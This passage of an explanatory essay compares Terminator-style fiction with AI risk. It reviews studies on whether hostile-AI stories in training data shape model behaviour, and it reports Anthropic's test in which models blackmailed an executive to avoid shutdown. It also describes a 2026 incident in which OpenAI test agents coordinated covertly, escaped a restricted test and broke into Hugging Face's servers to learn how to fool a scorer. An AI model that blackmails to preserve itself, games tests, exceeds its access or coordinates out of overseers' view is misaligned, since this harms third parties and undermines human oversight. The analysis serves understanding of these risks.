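The films' talk of self-awareness is more misleading, because skluug's two steps do not require a conscious machine. Yet Yglesias, who defends the comparison, writes that the question is whether it is plausible that Skynet learns rapidly and "becomes self-aware." Zador and LeCun similarly ask why a "sentient" AI would want to take over.

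Robot bodies can mislead people in a similar way. Yglesias cites a BBC article reassuring readers that AI is far from able to control a body. He calls this a red herring, since Skynet does most of its killing with missiles, which a computer can obviously fire. Someone who thinks androids are the danger might also choose the wrong precaution, such as keeping AI out of robots while connecting it to banks, power stations and military networks.

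Readers of skluug's essay objected that the films focus on a war with robots, and skluug called this the most glaring hole in the argument. One reader complained that the films spend hours on fights against robots and only minutes on why the computer attacked. Several thought there would be no war, because a superintelligent machine would win at once. Skluug answered that humanoid robots are a particularly unlikely route to a takeover but an easy one to picture. Skluug also argued that if the films leave out superintelligence because an even fight is more exciting, the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

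Yglesias also credits the films with placing the problem in an arms race. Sarah Connor blows up one company's research, but *Terminator 3* shows that this only delayed Skynet. He argues that in the real world the United States could not simply ban such research either, because that would give China, its rival, the lead. Still, he considers only sabotage, a ban by one country and building a safe system first. He does not discuss an agreement between rivals, which none of the films offers as a way out.

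### Which audience the comparison wins

As evidence that fiction can help, Skluug cites asteroid defence. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* attracted wide attention at about the time that work on asteroid defence won political support. But as Ord noted, people had also just watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the films may explain only part of that support. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

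The best reply to skluug came from a reader who argued that engineers and policy officials are busy and that their jobs reward practical thinking. They have to decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and they may suspect that someone who mentions *The Terminator* got the worry from the film. In a follow-up, skluug accepted that the comparison might attract some people and put off others, and withdrew the charge that rejecting it was "fundamentally dishonest". Skluug had been thinking of voters, whose support would matter if making AI safe required public money on the scale of green energy subsidies or the Apollo programme.

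Another reader, who often explains AI risk to people, said that mentioning the film usually made the danger feel more real to listeners and rarely made it less plausible. This is one person's impression, and listeners who found the comparison absurd may have been too polite to say so. In the survey experiment described earlier, a picture of Skynet hardly changed Americans' support for AI, which suggests that both sides may exaggerate the comparison's effect. But the experiment did not measure whether people took the speaker seriously, which is what Piper and skluug are arguing about. Yglesias doubts that the general public's opinion matters much here.

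Researchers can now illustrate AI risk with experiments instead of films. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a test in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An artificial test can mislead people, as a film can, but real models wrote the threats in this one.

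### Fictional evidence, for and against

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, published on 16 October 2007, Yudkowsky argued that people treat the plot of *The Terminator* as a historical precedent, as if it had happened on another planet. When someone suggests building a very intelligent AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film. He did not claim that viewers believed the films, and pointed out that nobody who had seen *Terminator 2* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story.

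A forecaster can say that three outcomes are possible and give each a probability, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky thought that someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very detailed possibility out of an enormous number without the evidence to justify it. Even if the answer is no, the conversation is now about who would win a war between people and robots, rather than what other kinds of AI people could build or what they could do beforehand to make it safe.

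A resemblance to fiction doesn't make a claim false either. Jules Verne published a novel about men flying around the Moon nearly a century before astronauts did it in 1968. Dismissing the Apollo programme because it sounded like Verne would have been the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky described, since it would have treated fiction as evidence against a claim rather than for it.

Both mistakes break the ordinary rule for updating a probability. The odds of a claim after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5 per cent. If she thinks Hollywood would have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was dangerous, those two likelihoods are equal, and seeing the film should leave her estimate at 5 per cent,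 however frightening or silly she found it.

Skluug suggests that the ratio is above 1, writing that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so. This reasoning has some merit, since a plot has to make some sense to hold an audience. But people also tell many stories about vampires, which don't exist. And if the plot is believable because of the two-step argument, a reader can examine that argument directly, and the film adds nothing to it.

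### Hostile AI in the training text

A newer worry is that the stories may affect AI itself. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing (*pretraining*). Companies then train it to act as a helpful assistant (*post-training*). If most of the AIs depicted in that writing deceive people and resist shutdown, a model told that it is an AI might behave the same way.

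Alexander Turner, who had earlier worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, made this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He was concerned about blog posts and research on dangerous AI as well as fiction. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and then an AI company to try the successful ones at scale. He later told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

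Transformer describes an experiment that shows how this could work. Researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, though it had only read descriptions of Pangolin and had never seen an example of its answers. Something similar happened by accident with Claude 4. During training, it sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, though the source was a set of research transcripts rather than a film.

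In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled study of the idea. They compared four small language models trained on different material about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and of fictional villains such as HAL. This took out about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included mock research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

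The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help it keep its goals, gain power or avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

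| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about bad AIs raised the rate of harmful choices only from 45 to 51 per cent in the situations they described, and did not change it in others. Random choice would give a rate of 50 per cent, so these figures may partly reflect a weak model choosing almost at random. Extra stories about good AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

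Removing text about AI also helped, which is the best evidence here that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed journalism and research along with fiction, so the result doesn't show how much HAL or Skynet contributed. Filtering may also have left the model with too little information about such situations to identify why the harmful choice would be tempting.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on extra stories of AI behaving well did so 9 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier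 for later training to remove.

These models are far less capable than the ones companies sell, and the tests measured their multiple-choice answers, not their actions. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat each training run, and they left out some of the post-training methods that leading companies use. Adding the good stories also lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

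### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In Anthropic's test, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In another version, the executive's life was at stake, and most models took actions that led to his death. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

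In May 2026 Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post on X quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The headlines were blunter, including Euronews's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) and, two days later, Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

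*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious, technical account. It attributes much of the problem to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no practice at using tools such as email. The researchers think that in the blackmail test, Claude read its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

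They have two main pieces of evidence. First, in a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Second, further training on invented stories about admirable AIs, none specifically about blackmail, made models behave better. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

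This shows that good stories can reduce the problem. To show that hostile stories caused it, Kutasov and colleagues would have needed to train a version of Claude without them and give it the same test. They also found a remedy that used no stories. After they trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, its average misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

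One model that chose blackmail had been told to serve American interests, and it wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so. This is close to Omohundro's argument that an AI would preserve itself as a means to its goal. Nobody can tell from what the model wrote whether it worked this out from its goal or repeated an argument from a novel or a paper on AI safety.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. According to a footnote cited by Silicon Canals, Sonnet 4.5 still resorted to blackmail in under 1 per cent of attempts, and later models may have read about the test. The website had itself presented internet science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail, and published a correction on 3 October 2026. Other kinds of misbehaviour have continued. In July, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from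 several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Some people conclude that writers should stop describing hostile AI. AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about it, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like an assistant, not like the Terminator. Claude does mostly behave that way in ordinary conversations, but Kutasov and colleagues describe a situation that post-training had not covered.

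The group's practical argument, which is harder to answer, is that one more story makes almost no difference to training data that already contains thousands about good and bad AIs. Companies choose what they train their models on, so they can leave out stories about bad AIs, label them as examples to avoid, or add stories about good ones. The group compares asking people not to write such stories to locking yourself in a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything people have ever written, then begging them not to mention Death Valley.

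## "Skynet Day": the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 seen through The Terminator

Anthropic's blackmail test used an invented company, but from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of a real one, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Within a week, news sites in America and Asia were calling 22 July "Skynet Day".

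### What the agents were trying to do

Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers, Wijk and Cotra, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI systems can attack flawed software. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 found a way to write to one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

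Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

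OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning that 100 agents wrote during the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI gives more weight to solutions, calling the agents' attempts to look them up a primary driver of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate, because a record of a successful attempt would also show what the scorer had accepted, but on either account the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

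The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the dates they could cover. They had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents and checked samples by hand. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The officers in *Terminator 3* take a similar risk with Skynet. But the investigators knew which system they were relying on, and Hugging Face had detected the break-in without their help.

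### Who called it "Skynet Day"

In their Associated Press article of 26 July, Kellman and Bahr called "Skynet Day" "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026". The full text, which the Washington news station WTOP carried, doesn't name anyone who had used the phrase. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* attributes it to social media, HotNews.ro's Romanian report *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* to people online, and Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* to "some in the AI safety community".

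The date is a strange choice because it marks a day when people were reacting to the news. The attack had ended nine days earlier, and OpenAI (2026) announced its part in it on 21 July. Hindustan Times dates the announcement to 22 July, perhaps because it was already the 22nd in India.

The phrase "Skynet Day" is older than the break-in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Calling John Connor! Skynet will destroy humanity tomorrow, sorta* reports that James Cameron acknowledged the day on Twitter in April 2011, when fans were marking the date of the machines' attack in the *Terminator* television series. He said that global warming was the real threat.

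In 2026 the phrase "Skynet Day" spread widely, but largely through one Associated Press story. ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), AsiaOne's *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi* (2026), from Singapore, and The Vindicator's *'Skynet Day'* (2026), from Ohio, are all copies of it. HotNews.ro repeats several of its film comparisons. Someone who saw the phrase on five websites may have read the same two journalists five times, which is little evidence of how many other people were using it.

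*The Terminator* is only one of the films in the article. Kellman and Bahr write that the news reminded many people of the alien queen learning to use a lift in *Aliens*, the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park*, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. Two of these three scenes are about animals. Like the break-in, all three are shocking because a barrier turns out to no longer work, and a viewer can feel that shock without any theory of a computer's goals.

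### The break-in beside Skynet and the wish stories

| | Skynet in *Terminator 2* | Wish stories | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal given | Strategic defence, never spelled out | A wish that leaves something out | Pass a test by one permitted method |
| Access | Congress gives it the missiles | Comes with the wish | Agents broke out of a restricted test |
| Self-preservation | Starts a war to avoid shutdown | Usually none | Some agents gave up their own runs |
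| Hostility | Treats people as enemies | Usually none | No sign that harm was the aim |
| Human response | Operators panic and try to switch it off | The wisher regrets it too late | OpenAI noticed after the attack |

The finding about motive fits the wish stories better than Skynet, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. But the ExploitGym instructions ruled out other methods, whereas Midas forgot to make an exception to his wish. The equivalent of a badly worded wish probably came earlier, during training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common in one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then reinforced it. This is specification gaming, as in METR's tests of o3, though o3, unlike these agents, understood how its work would be scored.

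A genie also normally delivers what the words of the wish require. The attack on Hugging Face did nothing for the agents' scores.

This failure gives the incident something in common with stories about mistakes. If someone had told the agents how the scorer really worked, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They would probably have handed in the answers they had and still passed dishonestly.

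*WarGames*, which the Associated Press article does not mention, is closer to the break-in than *The Terminator* in one respect, because WOPR, like OpenAI's agents, is only trying to win. But unlike WOPR, the agents often knew when they had gone beyond what they were asked to do. Fortune (2026) told readers in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had frequently written that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this but reasoned that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

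On self-preservation, the agents were almost the opposite of Skynet. To learn about the scorer, some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One had a large computing budget left and hesitated, but it concluded that a sacrifice was "rational" because it believed its earlier cheating had already ruined its chance of passing. Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours and gave in when a fellow agent reminded it of its promise.

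This is what Omohundro's argument would predict for a system that values staying on only as a means. The other half of the argument, that access and resources help with almost any goal, also fits the evidence. Of the 100 agents examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing systems. By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Omohundro's argument, which people use to explain Skynet, therefore describes these agents better than Skynet itself does.

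Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. When another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for private data, a third vetoed the idea as manipulation. Some agents declined to take part. But these scruples seldom stopped the other agents, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

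The people involved also behaved differently from those in the film, where Skynet's operators understand the danger at once and try to shut it down. An OpenAI team saw signs of the messages and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant. An automatic alert finally led to the agents on 19 July, and OpenAI then began stopping the test runs. Like the machine owners Wiener worried about, it had been able to turn the system off but had not known that it should. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitoring.

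By the definition of an AI takeover, then, this wasn't one. People could overrule the agents as soon as they found them.

### Many agents and no Skynet

The strangest part of the incident is that hundreds of separate agents organised themselves, and neither comparison helps much in understanding it. Skynet is one mind with many bodies, and a genie usually works alone. The sorcerer's apprentice ends up with two brooms, but they never communicate with each other.

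OpenAI's agents divided the work, recruited volunteers and invented rules for pausing or vetoing plans. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and, in one case, allowed about forty seconds for objections before going ahead. After confusion about who had sent which messages, they began signing important ones cryptographically.

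This organisation could weaken an agent's restraint. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, although no human had given any. Among the older films, *Colossus* is the closest parallel, because its two computers, Colossus and Guardian, become far more dangerous once they can talk to each other. But they have the same task and soon act as one, whereas the agents had different tasks, and some abandoned theirs to help the others.

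### Arguments over the comparison

Kellman and Bahr argue that Cameron's film increasingly looks like a forecast, though they say the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Others took the event just as seriously without comparing it to the film. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, called it "the first true AI safety incident". OpenAI called it a "warning shot", as did Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She added that it might be the last such warning.

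Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" on 22 July. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that people were confusing autonomy with "faulty reward functions" on a task the AI had been directed to do. The later reports support her point about reward functions. They are harder to reconcile with her point that the AI had been directed to do the task, because OpenAI had directed its agents to attack practice targets and the agents knew that Hugging Face was not one.

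Hunter, in *Should we be concerned about the alleged OpenAI leak?*, also explains the break-in as specification gaming rather than in science-fiction terms, and suspects that a frightening story suited OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares. OpenAI did have that incentive, but it did not invent the attack for publicity, because Hugging Face had disclosed it five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

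Hindustan Times observes that many people say "Skynet" whenever an AI does something its makers did not intend. It counts incidents at four companies between April and August. In the cases at Anthropic and Meta, an outside testing firm had given the models internet access by mistake. The model from the Chinese company Moonshot got out of its test environment but attacked nobody. Calling all of these incidents "Skynet" hides whether the remedy is to train the model better or to configure the network correctly.

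Another complaint is that Skynet distracts people from weapons that armies already use. Zador and LeCun made this argument about takeover fears in general in 2019. The Associated Press article is a partial counterexample, since it moves from Skynet to Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target independently. The article also quotes a phrase that General Paul Selva, then the second-highest American officer, used in 2016. He called the problem of machines that can make lethal decisions before people have agreed on rules "the Terminator conundrum". In this case, the film served as a way to introduce readers to the weapons. It is less useful for explaining Lavender itself, where the worry is that people will trust a computer's list too readily, which could kill someone even if nobody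 lost control of the system.

### Congress and the White House after the summer

According to Hunter, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and Lieu spoke of models "going rogue". The bill would require a way to shut down powerful systems. An off switch is the right defence against Skynet, but OpenAI's problem in July was that it did not know what its agents were doing.

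In September the comparison was to Frankenstein. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported on lawmakers who wanted AI rules before the midterm elections. Frankenstein fits 2026 better than *The Terminator* in one respect, because the companies building the systems were themselves giving warnings. That month Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists Cotra among the speakers, so senators could question someone who had read the agents' messages.

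Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December. He relied on scientists' warnings and recent cyberattacks, not on films, in the passages reported in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Two days later, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) said that models had "gone rogue" and raised the prospect of AI escaping human control, also without using Skynet to explain the danger. Two articles can't establish that politicians had dropped the comparison, but they do show that a speaker in late 2026 could describe a takeover with examples from the news, which nobody could do in 1984.

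President Trump encouraged the industry to regulate itself, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies. Any public fear caused by the July incident had not yet led to binding rules.

Sanders cited polling in which 81 per cent of Americans said Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and 70 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities. Neither figure measures belief in a Skynet, and people may oppose a data centre because of the noise or their electricity bills.

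The headlines are no better as a measure of what readers believe. An editor who prints "Skynet Day" expects readers to recognise the name, and most of them probably do. But a reader can recognise it and think the comparison silly, and few Americans in the 2020 survey thought of Skynet first when asked about AI. It would take an experiment to find out how the name affects readers' understanding. The same Associated Press article ran under several headlines, so researchers could assign those headlines at random and ask readers what they thought the agents were trying to do. Most of the agents were trying to find out how a test was marked, but readers who saw "Skynet Day" might be more likely to answer that the agents were trying to harm people or avoid being switched off.
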